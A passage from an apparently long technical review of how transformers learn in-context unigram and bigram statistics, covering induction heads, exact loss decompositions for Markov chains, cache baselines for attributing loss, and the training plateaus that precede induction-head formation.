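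The effect of a given β depends on the length of the text and the number of matches. At the third "Captain" in the ferry passage, both matches lead to "Orlu", but the head also attends to 52 other positions. With e^β = 9, "Orlu" gets a probability of only 0.26, for a loss of 1.4 nats. With e^β = 1,000, it gets 0.97 and the loss is 0.03. Over 500 tokens, a head with e^β = 100 would put 86% of its weight on bigram frequencies after a word with 30 earlier occurrences, such as "the", but only 17% after a word with one, such as a rare name. The rest would go to unigram frequencies. To copy a name reliably after a single mention, the head would need a much larger β.

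### What trained transformers do

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains in which each token depends on the previous two, with a vocabulary of five tokens and a new chain for every sequence. They trained some models with the beginning-of-sequence token and some without it.

In one version of the task, the probabilities after each pair of tokens were unrelated to those after any other pair. The best predictor then counts only exact matches and adds a constant to every count. Models with the beginning-of-sequence token learned this almost perfectly, dividing their attention between exact matches and that token. Models without it also came close to the best possible predictions. They spread some attention over partial matches, which roughly substituted for the constant.

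In the other version, pairs that ended in the same token had similar probabilities, as they often do in language, so partial matches were useful evidence. The models used them even when the marker was available, and did better than every counter that only added a fixed constant. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older one. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers, the matching strengths for the two tokens, did as well as the fully trained models. A standard transformer showed the same attention pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the simplified architecture used for the proof.

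These experiments support the formula for two-token contexts, and the one-token version used above is its simplest case. D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper models and natural text to future work. With a vocabulary of five tokens, partial matches are common and every successor soon appears, whereas most word pairs in a document occur only once.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on excerpts from four novels. Positions that followed a one-token match got 1.7 times a head's average attention at the same distance. The ratio was 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. These figures average over all 1,024 heads, most of which do other things. In one head, the ratio was 21 for one token and 176 for two. Longer matches therefore get more attention in a pretrained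 model too, roughly as soft matching over several tokens predicts.

Oskin also tested which earlier occurrence the heads copy from, using 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. Oskin took a simple text-based predictor and added a rule that predicts whatever followed the occurrence these heads attended to. This raised the predictor's agreement with Mistral's top choice by 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the latest occurrence instead raised agreement by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and copying the most frequent successor, as a bigram counter would, raised it by 0.2 to 0.6. Copying from the occurrence with the longest match came closest to the heads, at 0.8 to 1.0 points.

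In about a tenth of the cases where the rule made a prediction, the heads led to the right token and the longest match led to a wrong one. The earlier occurrence the heads used usually shared only the current token with the context, and it often came from the same scene. For example, after "to pay the", they drew on "to tell the coach" from a little earlier in the story, which no count of literal n-grams would single out.

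The ranking puts bigram counting last, but it may understate what counting contributes, because the text-based predictor already seems to use earlier successors. The test also scores only the top choice, while much of the benefit of averaging comes from how it divides probability among several candidates. Oskin disabled none of the heads, so the results show what their attention could predict but not how much Mistral depends on it.

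### Are bigram statistics an alternative to induction heads?

The same circuit can count unigrams, count bigrams or copy, depending on its settings. Attributing the lower loss on "Orlu" to bigram statistics therefore doesn't rule out induction heads, which may have computed those statistics.

The overlap complicates experiments that disable heads. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling the induction heads of pretrained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on synthetic sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse, and disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. The task therefore required induction heads, but this kind of result can't show whether a head copies or averages. With moderate β, disabling the heads also removes some unigram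 counting.

Transformers can also use bigram statistics without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit in transformers trained on a limited set of Markov chains. The first layer encoded each pair of neighboring tokens, and the second averaged these codes over the whole sequence without matching anything to the current token. The average identified which training chain had produced the sequence, and the model then used that chain's probabilities, stored in its weights. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from another chain's sequence, the model switched to the other chain's probabilities.

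This is closer to recognizing a topic than to counting, but Gibson and colleagues show that such a circuit can, in principle, also predict from the bigram frequencies of chains it has never encountered. A language model that worked this way would use bigram statistics without induction heads, so the two circuits could be real alternatives. Because both can produce the same predictions, determining which one a model uses would require evidence from inside the model, such as where its heads attend.

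The predictors themselves are easier to compare because they assign different probabilities to the same token. Unigram and bigram frequencies already differ at the third "Captain", but averaging and copying differ only if the current token has already been followed by at least two different tokens, as "no" has in the ferry passage.

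## Dividing the loss at each position between the sources

Any division of the loss on ordinary text between counting and copying is an estimate, because nobody knows the text's true probabilities. For a Markov chain, the contributions of unigram and bigram frequencies can be calculated exactly.

### An exact split for Markov chains

Suppose a chain has k different tokens. A predictor that gives each of them a probability of 1/k has an average loss of log k. One that knows how often each token occurs in the long run has a loss of H, the entropy of those frequencies. One that knows how often each token follows each other token has a loss of h, the entropy rate. No predictor can do better on average, because the tokens before the current one carry no further information. The total gain over uniform guessing is therefore

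log k − h = (log k − H) + (H − h),

where log k − H comes from unigram frequencies and H − h from bigram frequencies.

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, give a version for any stationary source. They start from the logarithm of the alphabet size and record how much the uncertainty falls each time the predictor can use blocks one token longer. These reductions and the entropy rate add up to the starting value. A Markov chain has at most two nonzero reductions, while text has a very long series of them. The title refers to the fact that structure a predictor ignores looks like randomness, as H − h does for a unigram predictor.

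In a chain with two tokens, A and B, suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 after A, and B with probability 0.8 after B. In the long run, two-thirds of the tokens are A, because moves from A to B (2/3 × 0.1) then balance moves from B to A (1/3 × 0.2). Uniform guessing has a loss of log 2 = 0.693 nats. Predicting with the frequencies 2/3 and 1/3 lowers the loss to H = 0.637. The entropy of the next token is 0.325 after A and 0.500 after B, so h = 2/3 × 0.325 + 1/3 × 0.500 = 0.384.

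Unigram frequencies thus contribute 0.057 nats (18% of the gain) and bigrams 0.253 nats (82%). The unigram contribution is small because neither token is rare, and the bigram contribution is larger because both tokens tend to repeat.

The split also works for single tokens. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) writes the logarithm of a token's probability as a unigram term plus a correction for each context token, from the nearest to the most distant. For the two-token chain, only the nearest token needs a correction. The table shows how much each statistic lowers the loss relative to uniform guessing.

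| Current and next token | Share of cases | Unigram part | Bigram part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 60% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| A, B | 7% | −0.41 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| B, A | 7% | 0.29 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| B, B | 27% | −0.41 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Average | | 0.057 | 0.253 | 0.310 |

Knowing the unigram frequencies raises the loss on every B, because B is the rarer token. It still lowers the average loss, because A is twice as common as B.

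### The cost of estimating from the context

These figures assume the predictor already knows the frequencies. A model can learn them during training if every sequence comes from the same chain. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed chain of zeros and ones that never produces two ones in a row, and the loss reached its final level after one token of context. If each sequence comes from a new chain, the model has to estimate the frequencies from the t tokens so far, and estimation errors add to the loss.

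The size of this addition comes from universal coding, the study of how to compress data from an unknown source. An ideal code for a token with probability p has length −log p, so compression and prediction are the same problem here. According to Ryabko and Astola's *Adaptive Coding and Prediction of Sources with Large and Infinite Alphabets*, the extra loss of the best predictor for independent tokens approaches (k − 1)/2t nats. The k token frequencies sum to one, so k − 1 of them are free, and each adds 1/2t. With k = 2, this is the extra loss from having to learn a coin's bias, and the transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained on coin flips followed it closely.

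The unigram loss term also applies to a Markov chain, although its tokens are not independent. Runs of the same token make the counts less reliable, but they also make the next token more likely to match recent ones, and to a first approximation these two effects cancel.

Estimation error adds more loss to bigram prediction than to unigram prediction because each of the k tokens has its own k − 1 free frequencies. If a token makes up a share π of the sequence, it has about πt recorded successors, so estimation error adds (k − 1)/(2πt) to the loss when predicting after it. Estimates for rare tokens are therefore poor, but the predictor seldom uses them. Weighting each token's added loss by its share π cancels the π in the denominator, so each token adds (k − 1)/(2t) to the average loss, and all k tokens together add k(k − 1)/(2t).

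*Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (Han, Jana and Wu, 2021) gives the total extra loss over the first n tokens as about (k − 1)/2 · log n for independent tokens and k(k − 1)/2 · log n for a Markov chain. The extra loss at each position is the rate at which this total grows.

Han and colleagues also prove that the extra loss at a single position can be higher, of order (k²/t) · log(t/k²) in the worst case for chains with three or more tokens. Their example is a three-token chain that tends to stay on one token for a large part of the sequence before it moves to the other two, whose transition probabilities are unknown. If it moves late, the predictor has few observations to learn from. This problem disappears for chains that move between tokens quickly enough, such as the A–B chain, which switches every seven or eight tokens on average.

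At position t, the expected losses are therefore about

unigram: H + (k − 1)/2t

bigram: h + k(k − 1)/2t

and they are equal at

t = (k − 1)² / (2(H − h)).

Unigram counts predict better until this position, after which bigram counts do. For the A–B chain, the formula gives t ≈ 2, so bigram counts predict better almost from the start. For a chain with 20 distinct tokens and H − h = 0.5, it gives t = 361.

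The formula is only a rough guide when k² exceeds t, because some of the chain's k² possible pairs can't have occurred yet. With k = 20 and t = 50, it puts the extra loss from estimating bigram frequencies at 3.8 nats, but uniform guessing has a total loss of only 3.0. The crossing point falls in this unreliable range whenever H − h is more than about half a nat. A real predictor also doesn't have to switch abruptly, since an induction head with soft matching can mix unigram and bigram frequencies.

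Even the unigram formula fails for a vocabulary as large as a language model's. With 65,536 tokens and t = 500, it gives an extra loss of 66 nats, while uniform guessing has a total loss of 11.1 nats. Counting still works on text for two reasons. First, a document uses only a small part of the vocabulary. Ryabko and Astola analyze a predictor that reserves a single share of probability for all tokens that have not occurred yet. Its long-run extra loss is the same as if the vocabulary had s + 1 tokens, where s is the number that the source actually uses. For a source with 200 tokens, the best version of this predictor has an extra loss of roughly 200/2t, or 0.2 nats at position 500. Second, training gives the model a good initial guess, so it only has to learn how the document differs from the corpus.

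### What a score from token 50 to token 500 would miss

Applied to the A–B chain, the formulas give these losses:

| Tokens so far | Uniform guessing | Unigram counts | Bigram counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.484 |
| 50 | 0.693 | 0.647 | 0.404 |
| 500 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.386 |
| No limit | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.384 |

A model that predicted from bigram counts would have an in-context learning score of 0.404 − 0.386 = 0.018 nats, which is 6% of the 0.310 nats that the context can provide. The model would gain almost all of the other 94% before token 50, and the score doesn't include gains that early.

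The score also distorts the split between unigrams and bigrams. Between tokens 50 and 500, the loss falls by 0.009 nats with unigram counts and by 0.018 with bigram counts. Unigrams appear to account for half of the score, but they account for only 18% of the full gain. This is because the score measures how much estimation errors shrink between the two positions, which depends on how many frequencies there are to learn, not on how useful they are.

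Text contains far more to learn, so much more of the learning happens after token 50, and the score reaches 0.4 nats. But the score is probably distorted in a similar way. A document's language and its rate of commas are mostly clear by token 50, so they add little to the score however much they lower the loss, while a name that first appears at token 200 can contribute fully.

### A series of baselines for text

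For text, the losses of actual predictors have to take the place of log k, H and h. One way to do this is to score the same tokens with a series of predictors, each of which adds one source to the previous one:

1. The base is the language model itself, but it sees only the last few tokens, such as 16.
2. A unigram cache adds the frequencies of all tokens so far in the document.
3. A bigram cache adds the frequencies of the tokens that have followed the current one.
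4. A longest-match copier finds the earlier passage that agrees with the most recent tokens for the longest stretch and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

The full model, which sees the whole context, provides the target. If L_i(n) is the average loss of predictor i with n preceding tokens, the share of the gap that it closes is

share_i(n) = (L_base(n) − L_i(n)) / (L_base(n) − L_full(n)).

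For example, if the loss at some position were 3.6 nats for the base, 3.5 for the base with a unigram cache and 3.1 for the full model, word counts would close 20% of the gap between the base and the full model. This share is undefined at the start of a text, where both models receive the same tokens and the gap is zero, and it is unstable wherever the gap is small. It can be negative if adding a cache raises the loss.

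Most parts of this approach have been published before. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, scored each token with every context length from 1 to 1,023. Cache models and mixtures of n-gram counts are decades old. Adding these predictors to a transformer with a shortened context, and expressing their gains at each position as shares of the gap, is a proposal rather than an established method.

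If the base and the target are the same model, they have the same stored knowledge, so the gap between their losses measures only the value of the more distant context. This test is fair if the model's training texts often began in the middle of a document, as they did for the models Cífka and Liutkus used, two versions of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Other models may need some training on such texts before their short-context losses are meaningful.

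Cífka and Liutkus's results, from eight documents totaling about 20,700 tokens, suggest how long the window should be. Most of the improvement came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. GPT-J's loss leveled off at around 16 to 64 tokens for most parts of speech. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest category with short contexts, but their loss fell below that of common nouns at 162 tokens and kept falling after that. Much of the improvement beyond a short window therefore comes from predicting names, where caches are strongest.

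No window length cleanly separates grammar from counting. A 64-token window often contains an earlier use of the same name, so some of the loss reduction from repetition is attributed to the base. An 8-token window cuts off part of a long sentence, and the caches can't supply the missing grammatical information. Repeating the measurement with windows of 16, 32 and 64 tokens would show how much the shares depend on window length.

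The caches need mixing weights that grow with the evidence. *Nacrith* (2026), a text compressor that combines a neural model with running n-gram counts, has a suitable rule that gives the tokens that followed a context a weight of m/(m + 5), where m is the number of times the context has occurred, and leaves the rest to shorter contexts. The weight is 1/6 after one occurrence, 1/2 after five and 0.9 after 45. A smaller constant than 5 might work better in a short document, where a single "Captain Orlu" is already strong evidence. The weights should be fitted on separate documents, since fitting them to the test documents would exaggerate the gains.

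*Nacrith* also adds one to every token's count so that no probability is zero. This is harmless in a long file but badly distorts a unigram cache over 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a name that has occurred five times would get a probability of 6/50,500, or 0.01%, even though its actual frequency is 1%. The base model already keeps every probability above zero, so the cache can use plain frequencies.

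The copier can help only where the text repeats itself. In the training data of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the context.

To connect these shares with the in-context learning score, let G(n) be the gap between the base and the full model at position n. Then

L_full(50) − L_full(500) = [L_base(50) − L_base(500)] + [G(500) − G(50)].

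If the base predicts equally well at both positions, the score equals the growth of the gap, and each source's contribution is the growth in the number of nats it recovers. But words later in a document tend to be harder for a model with a short window. When they are, the gap grows by more than the score, and the extra growth also comes from the distant context.

The differences are small compared with the noise. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, an average over 10,000 documents has a standard error of 0.03 nats at each position, and the difference between two positions has a standard error of about 0.04 nats. Averaging over windows of positions reduces the error. Comparing the predictors on the same tokens helps even more, because a surprising token raises the loss of all of them.

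### Why the order of adding matters

The third "Captain" in the ferry passage shows how much the order can change the result. "Orlu" makes up 2 of the 55 tokens so far and has followed "Captain" both times. Suppose the base gives it a probability of one in ten million, which gives a loss of 16.1 nats, and each cache has a fixed weight of 0.1.

If the unigram cache is added first, it raises the probability to 0.1 × 2/55 = 0.0036 and lowers the loss by 10.5 nats. The bigram cache then lowers the loss by another 3.3 nats. If the bigram cache is added first, it raises the probability to 0.1 and lowers the loss by 13.8 nats, and the unigram cache then lowers it by only 0.03 nats. The final prediction is practically the same in both orders, but the unigram cache's share of the improvement is 76% when it is added first and 0.2% when it is added second.

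The same thing happens with averages over many tokens. In an invented example, the total drop in loss to explain is 0.40 nats. The unigram cache alone recovers 0.12, the bigram cache alone 0.22, and both together 0.27.

| Order | Credit to unigrams | Credit to bigrams | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigrams first | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Bigrams first | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average of both orders | 0.085 | 0.185 | 0.13 |

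The two separate gains add up to 0.34, which is 0.07 more than the caches recover together. Either cache could provide this 0.07 on its own, and averaging over the orders gives each half. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. With the copier included, there are six orders, and the calculation requires a loss for each of the eight combinations of the three sources.

The average treats the sources as equals, but a full table of bigram counts contains the unigram counts. Adding up how often a token has followed each possible preceding token gives the number of times it has occurred. The exact split for the A–B chain has the same weakness. If bigram frequencies are credited first, they account for the whole gain of 0.310 nats, and the unigram share falls from 18% to zero.

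Giving both ends of the range is more informative. In the invented example, unigram counts could explain up to 0.12 nats, or 30% of the drop, but only 0.05 nats, or 13%, depends on them once bigram counts are available. The larger figure helps in judging whether the simplest explanation could be enough. The smaller figure is how much a model that already counted bigrams would gain by also counting single tokens.

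Sources can also help more together than they do separately. Goodman found that some improvements to n-gram models worked better in combination than either did alone. In that case, a source gets more credit when it is added later, so adding it first gives the low end of its range and adding it last gives the high end.

### Position in the document and length of context

Token 500 has more context than token 50, but it also comes from a different part of the document. Openings contain titles, introductions and names the reader doesn't know yet, so their tokens may be unusually hard or easy to predict. A falling loss curve reflects both this effect and the benefit of context.

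*Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset whose creator removed the effect by rotating every sequence, moving a random amount of text from the end to the beginning. Any position is then equally likely to come from any part of the original sequence. If the loss at token 100 is lower than at token 90, the difference must come from the ten extra tokens of context. The rotation makes the context slightly unnatural, because it leaves a break where the original end meets the original beginning. Cífka and Liutkus instead avoid the effect by keeping the predicted token fixed and changing only the amount of context before it.

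Lin and colleagues also warn against averaging perplexity over all tokens up to a given length, because the average can keep falling after the model has stopped benefiting from more context. Suppose the loss averages 3.4 nats over the first 1,000 tokens and stays at 3.0 from then on. The average over 2,000 tokens is 3.2, which looks like a benefit of longer context even though the loss is flat after token 1,000.

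The same confusion can affect measurements of copying. Comparing a model's loss on the first "Orlu" with its loss on the second doesn't isolate copying, because the second also has more context of every other kind. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) instead compares the loss on a repeated pair with the loss on the same pair after random tokens replace its earlier occurrences, which keeps the predicted token and its position the same. But the replacement removes the earlier word as well as the earlier pair, so the difference in loss includes any benefit from unigram counts.

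### A moving starting point

A model's loss at token 50 also falls during training. Suppose that it falls from 5.0 to 3.4 nats between two checkpoints, while the loss at token 500 falls from 4.6 to 3.0. The score is 0.4 at both checkpoints. Some of the improvement at token 50 may come from better use of the first 49 tokens, and the score would subtract that part. A constant score therefore doesn't show that in-context learning has stopped improving.

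Comparisons between models have the same problem. Besides the looped model, Kapl and colleagues tested a model that begins training with few layers and duplicates some of them along the way. It too had a higher score than an ordinary model, but its loss was also higher until around position 1,000.

Comparing the full model with its own short-window version at the same checkpoint avoids some of this, because general improvements affect both. But the shares still depend on how good the base is. Caches helped weak n-gram models and LSTMs much more than they helped transformers, and a unigram cache would probably recover more from an early checkpoint than from a late one. The percentages should therefore be reported with the gains in nats.

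### Topic or frequency?

A unigram cache can reproduce an improvement in the model's loss that didn't come from counting. "Ferry" is frequent in a text about ferries, and a model that had recognized the topic would expect the word even if it kept no count of it. The cache raises the probability of the same word, so the whole improvement is attributed to the cache. Recognizing the topic also makes "gangway" more likely before it has occurred. No cache can reproduce that gain, so it remains unexplained.

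Cífka and Liutkus's results have this ambiguity. Proper nouns in the context were especially informative for the larger models. They suggest that these models might use names learned in training to identify the topic, or might simply be better at copying names from far back, but their measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

A cache with counts from a different document on the same subject would control for topic. If it lowered the loss by 0.04 nats and the document's own counts lowered it by 0.12, about a third of the apparent frequency effect could be due to topic. Church's experiment with news articles suggests that topic alone would lower the loss much less than the document's own counts, at least for rare words. Shuffling the context does not separate the effects of frequency and topic, because it preserves both the counts and most clues to the topic.

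### Matching the loss without sharing the method

Even if a series of baselines closed the whole gap, that would not show that the model works the same way, because completely different predictions can have the same average loss. Suppose names and verbs are equally common. If a cache lowered the loss by 2 nats on names and not at all on verbs, and the model did the reverse, both would lower the average loss over the two by 1 nat.

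A stricter test compares entire predictions. Edelman and colleagues measured how far small transformers' predicted probabilities were from those of a unigram counter and a bigram counter. They examined attention separately and found that the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which connects the predictions to an induction head.

Without such evidence, we can infer little about the mechanism from a loss curve. Riechers and colleagues repeated their toy experiment with Mr Dursley and Mr Wonka using a GRU, a recurrent network without attention, which therefore can't have induction heads. Its loss showed the same sudden drop during training that other researchers associate with induction heads forming. Conversely, the same soft-matching circuit, analyzed by D'Angelo and colleagues, can match either the unigram or the bigram baseline, depending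 on its settings.

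## How models learn unigram and then bigram statistics on Markov chains

Small transformers trained on Markov chains first learn to predict from the unigram frequencies of the context. Much later, they switch quite suddenly to its bigram frequencies. Edelman and colleagues found this using a task where only the context helps prediction, so the gain from counting tokens is visible before any induction head exists.

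### The task

Every training sequence comes from a new Markov chain. A chain with k different tokens has k rows of transition probabilities, one for each possible current token. Edelman and colleagues drew each row from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all possible rows equally likely. They mostly used two or three tokens and sequences of length 100.

In their own summary of the work, they give this sequence of three tokens as an example:

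1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2

A predictor that ignores the context gives each token a probability of 1/3. Unigram frequencies give 0.2 for token 0, 0.6 for token 1 and 0.2 for token 2. Bigram frequencies give tokens 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, because each has followed token 2 once. The next token was 0, so the loss is 1.10 nats for the predictor that ignores the context, 1.61 for unigram frequencies and 0.69 for bigram frequencies.

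The best predictor for this task adds one to every bigram count, which gives probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

The model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It was attention-only, meaning it lacked the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers use to process each position separately between attention layers.

### Three stages of training

The model's loss fell quickly, then barely changed for a long time, and finally dropped again to almost the lowest possible level. To see how the model was predicting at each point, Edelman and colleagues measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the three strategies. KL divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the tokens come from another, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

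At the start, the model's predictions matched the uniform strategy. During the first drop, their divergence from the unigram strategy fell almost to zero and stayed there throughout the plateau. At the second drop, this divergence rose again, while the divergence from the bigram strategy fell. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the second drop came at different times.

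The attention patterns changed too. Both layers began by spreading their attention evenly and ended up matching the two-layer construction described earlier.

Gibson and colleagues examined the plateau more closely in two-layer transformers with feed-forward blocks. They replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. On the plateau, the first attention layer averaged over the context almost evenly, and a feed-forward block turned this average into a prediction. The current token and the second attention layer had almost no effect on the prediction.

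One layer is therefore enough to reach the unigram plateau but not to learn bigram statistics. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer models eight times longer, and the models never did noticeably better than unigram counting. Adding feed-forward blocks or changing how the models represent position made no difference.

When each token depends on the previous two, models learn in four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Edelman and colleagues used three heads per layer and sequences of 200 tokens here. Models with one head per layer never reached the trigram stage, because the first layer needs separate heads to attend one and two tokens back.

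### Why the loss stalls at the unigram level

To do better than unigram counting, the model has to change both layers, because changing either one alone barely lowers the loss. If the first layer attends evenly, each position contains a blend of all earlier tokens instead of just the previous one, so the second layer has almost nothing specific to match. If the second layer attends evenly, it doesn't use the first layer's information about previous tokens.

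Gibson and colleagues worked this out for their simplified transformer, in which the parameter δ controls attention to the previous position and β controls matching. Both are zero on the plateau. A rough calculation suggests that the loss there depends only on the product βδ, so changing just one of them doesn't change the loss. The product is also positive when both parameters are negative, so this doesn't explain why training always finds the useful direction.

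A more careful calculation gives

L ≈ L_unigram − c_β · β − c_δ · δ,

where c_β and c_δ are small and positive. The slope in δ exists because random chains have a slight tendency to return to the token before the current one. With ten tokens, the average chance of returning after two steps is about 10.8%, not 10%. The slope in β exists because tokens that often follow the current token also tend to have slightly more of it in the blend at their positions. As β and δ grow, each makes the other more useful, and the loss suddenly drops.

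Both slopes get smaller as sequences get longer. For sequences of length N, the theory predicts that the time to the second drop grows in proportion to N/log N if the model trains only on the last token, and to N/(log N)² if it trains on every token. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the first prediction in their simplified model and in a more standard transformer. The theory doesn't cover the more complex optimizers and position encodings in common use.

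They also tested the explanation for δ by randomly redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the tendency to return. As predicted, attention to the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

### The minimal model

Edelman and colleagues used an even simpler model to study how training reaches unigram counting in the first place. It gives each token w the score

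score(w) = Σ_i Σ_j v_j · W(x_n, x_{i−j+1}),

where x_n is the current token and i runs over the positions that contain w. The number v_j is the first layer's weight on the token j − 1 steps back, so v_1 applies to position i itself and v_2 to the position before it. W(a, b) is how strongly the second layer matches the current token a with a token b found there.

Both strategies have simple weights:

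- For unigrams, v_1 is 1, the other v_j are 0, and every entry of W is 1. Each occurrence of w adds one to its score.
- For bigrams, v_2 is 1, the other v_j are 0, and W is 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. An occurrence of w adds one only if the token before it matches the current token.

Suppose training starts with all the v_j equal and all the entries of W equal. For two tokens and sequences of length t, the first step of gradient descent increases v_j roughly in proportion to (t − j + 1)(t − j + 2)/2. With t = 100, this is 5,050 for v_1, 4,950 for v_2 and 1,326 for v_50. The weight needed for bigram counting, v_2, grows 2% less than the unigram weight, v_1, and its growth does not stand out from that of neighboring weights.

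This happens because a uniform W treats all tokens the same. Whichever position the first layer attends to, the result adds one to the count for w, so the gradient only pushes the model toward counting. The weight v_1 grows most because every position can attend to itself, while only later positions can attend many steps back.

In the same step, W's entries for identical tokens grow about four times as fast as its other entries. But if the step is small, W stays nearly uniform, and together with the larger v_1 this gives unigram counting. Which token the first layer attends to matters only once W distinguishes matches from mismatches, so the second layer has to start doing this before the first can learn to attend to the previous token. At the second step, v_2 becomes the largest weight.

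The analysis also predicts that, on the way to the bigram solution, the first layer should favor tokens an odd number of steps back, such as three or five, even though only one step back is useful. In a two-token chain, a match d steps back is informative in proportion to λ^(d+1), where λ measures how strongly the chain tends to repeat or alternate tokens. When d is odd, the exponent is even, so the effect has the same sign in every chain, whereas when d is even, the effects from repeating and alternating chains largely cancel. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop.

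However, the minimal model spends little or no time at the unigram solution, even though it can represent that solution. Edelman and colleagues believe that the same mechanism produces the long plateau in transformers, but they have not proved this. The evidence that the second layer learns first is also less clear in transformers than in the minimal model.

Bietti and colleagues found a similar order in their task with trigger characters. They froze parts of a simplified two-layer transformer for the first 300 training steps. The matrices that direct attention learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix, which determines which token to favor based on what the head attends to, had learned to copy. The output matrix could learn while attention was spread evenly over the context, because the correct character is always in the context after a trigger's first occurrence. Its predictions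 were poor at this stage, but it learned what it needed for the later steps.

### A stumbling block

To test whether the unigram stage helps the model learn bigrams, Edelman and colleagues trained it only on chains that use all tokens equally often, where unigram counting is no better than guessing. The plateau disappeared, and the model learned bigrams faster, even when tested on the original mix of chains. They also tried adding sequences of independent tokens, for which unigram counting is optimal, until these made up 25% of the data. The model still saw the same useful sequences as before, but the induction head formed later, although the final loss was somewhat lower. The unigram solution thus seems to delay learning bigrams. This is compatible with what Bietti and colleagues found if learning to copy from evenly spread attention helps the model, but rewarding it for keeping attention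 even does not.

### Near-stationary points

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved a more general result about plateaus. When the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, predictors based on shorter n-grams are near-stationary points of the loss, where its gradient is almost zero.

The A–B chain from the previous section shows why. The next token is A with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, and two-thirds of all tokens are A. A unigram predictor always gives A a probability of 0.667, which is 0.233 too low after A and 0.467 too high after B. Since A is twice as common as B, these errors cancel on average. A small change to the weights that raises the probability of A equally in both cases therefore doesn't lower the average loss. To improve, the model has to make different predictions after A and B, and Varre and colleagues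 showed that at these points no small change to a single weight achieves this.

The proof concerns a simplified two-layer transformer with some of its weights fixed. It uses the loss averaged over all possible data, with no penalty on large weights (regularization). The gradient reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, which is why the term is "near-stationary". This fits Gibson and colleagues' finding that the slopes on the plateau shrink as sequences get longer.

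The result explains why training slows down at these predictors, but not why it reaches them in a particular order. Under certain assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two steps back is also a stationary point. But in Varre and colleagues' trigram experiment, with five tokens and sequences of 32, both first-layer heads attended evenly at first and then switched to the previous token, and one later moved to the token two steps back. The proof also doesn't cover how training escapes from a plateau, which Gibson and colleagues' slopes explain for the step from unigrams to bigrams.

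### How many chains does the model need to see?

In the original task, a model can't memorize chains because each sequence has a new one. Gibson and colleagues instead trained on a fixed set of K chains with ten tokens each. For almost every K, predictions early in training were closest to unigram counting. What came next depended on K:

- Below about 94 chains, the model memorized them. It recognized the current chain first from its unigram frequencies and later, with the averaging circuit described earlier, from its bigram frequencies. It never learned to predict new chains.
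- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it formed an induction head and could predict new chains, but with enough further training it went back to memorized ones.
- Above about 7,000 chains, it seems to keep the induction head indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model memorizes the chains relative to how quickly it forms an induction head. More chains slow down memorization but don't affect how long an induction head takes to form. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the model the identity of the chain it was reading. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the model can store and retrieve. Its value is extrapolated, and a second method put it at about 5,000.

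Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that model size matters too. They used chains with 30 tokens and varied the number of training chains from 1 to 10,000 and the length of the model's internal vectors from 8 to 512. Large models trained on few chains memorized them and kept their attention uniform. Models with vectors of up to 32 numbers neither memorized many chains nor learned to estimate new ones. Only larger models trained on many chains developed the induction pattern.

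Lepage and colleagues also found that a model trained on one chain, with its tokens randomly relabeled in every sequence, learned to estimate new chains about as well as a model trained on a different chain each time. So a model doesn't need varied underlying patterns, as long as the tokens filling them keep changing. Text may have a similar effect, since many stories use different names in the same ways.

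### Lower loss at later positions before induction heads

A model on the unigram plateau already predicts later tokens better than early ones, because its frequency estimates improve as the context grows. In the A–B chain, unigram counting used no induction head but still had half the in-context learning score of bigram counting. A positive score is therefore not evidence that induction heads have formed.

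The second drop in loss measures only what bigrams add to unigrams, not how much the model gained earlier. For random chains with two tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats. On average, knowing the token frequencies lowers the loss to 0.56, and knowing the transition probabilities lowers it to 0.48. Unigrams thus provide about 60% of the total gain, and the model already has this part before the second drop, when the induction head forms. In the A–B chain, unigrams provide only 18%.

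Disabling the induction head after training could give a different estimate of its effect on the loss than watching it form. Once the model has switched to bigrams, it may no longer have a separate unigram circuit to use when the head is disabled. The loss could then rise by the whole 0.21 nats, although it fell by only 0.08 nats when the head formed.

### From a few tokens to a whole vocabulary

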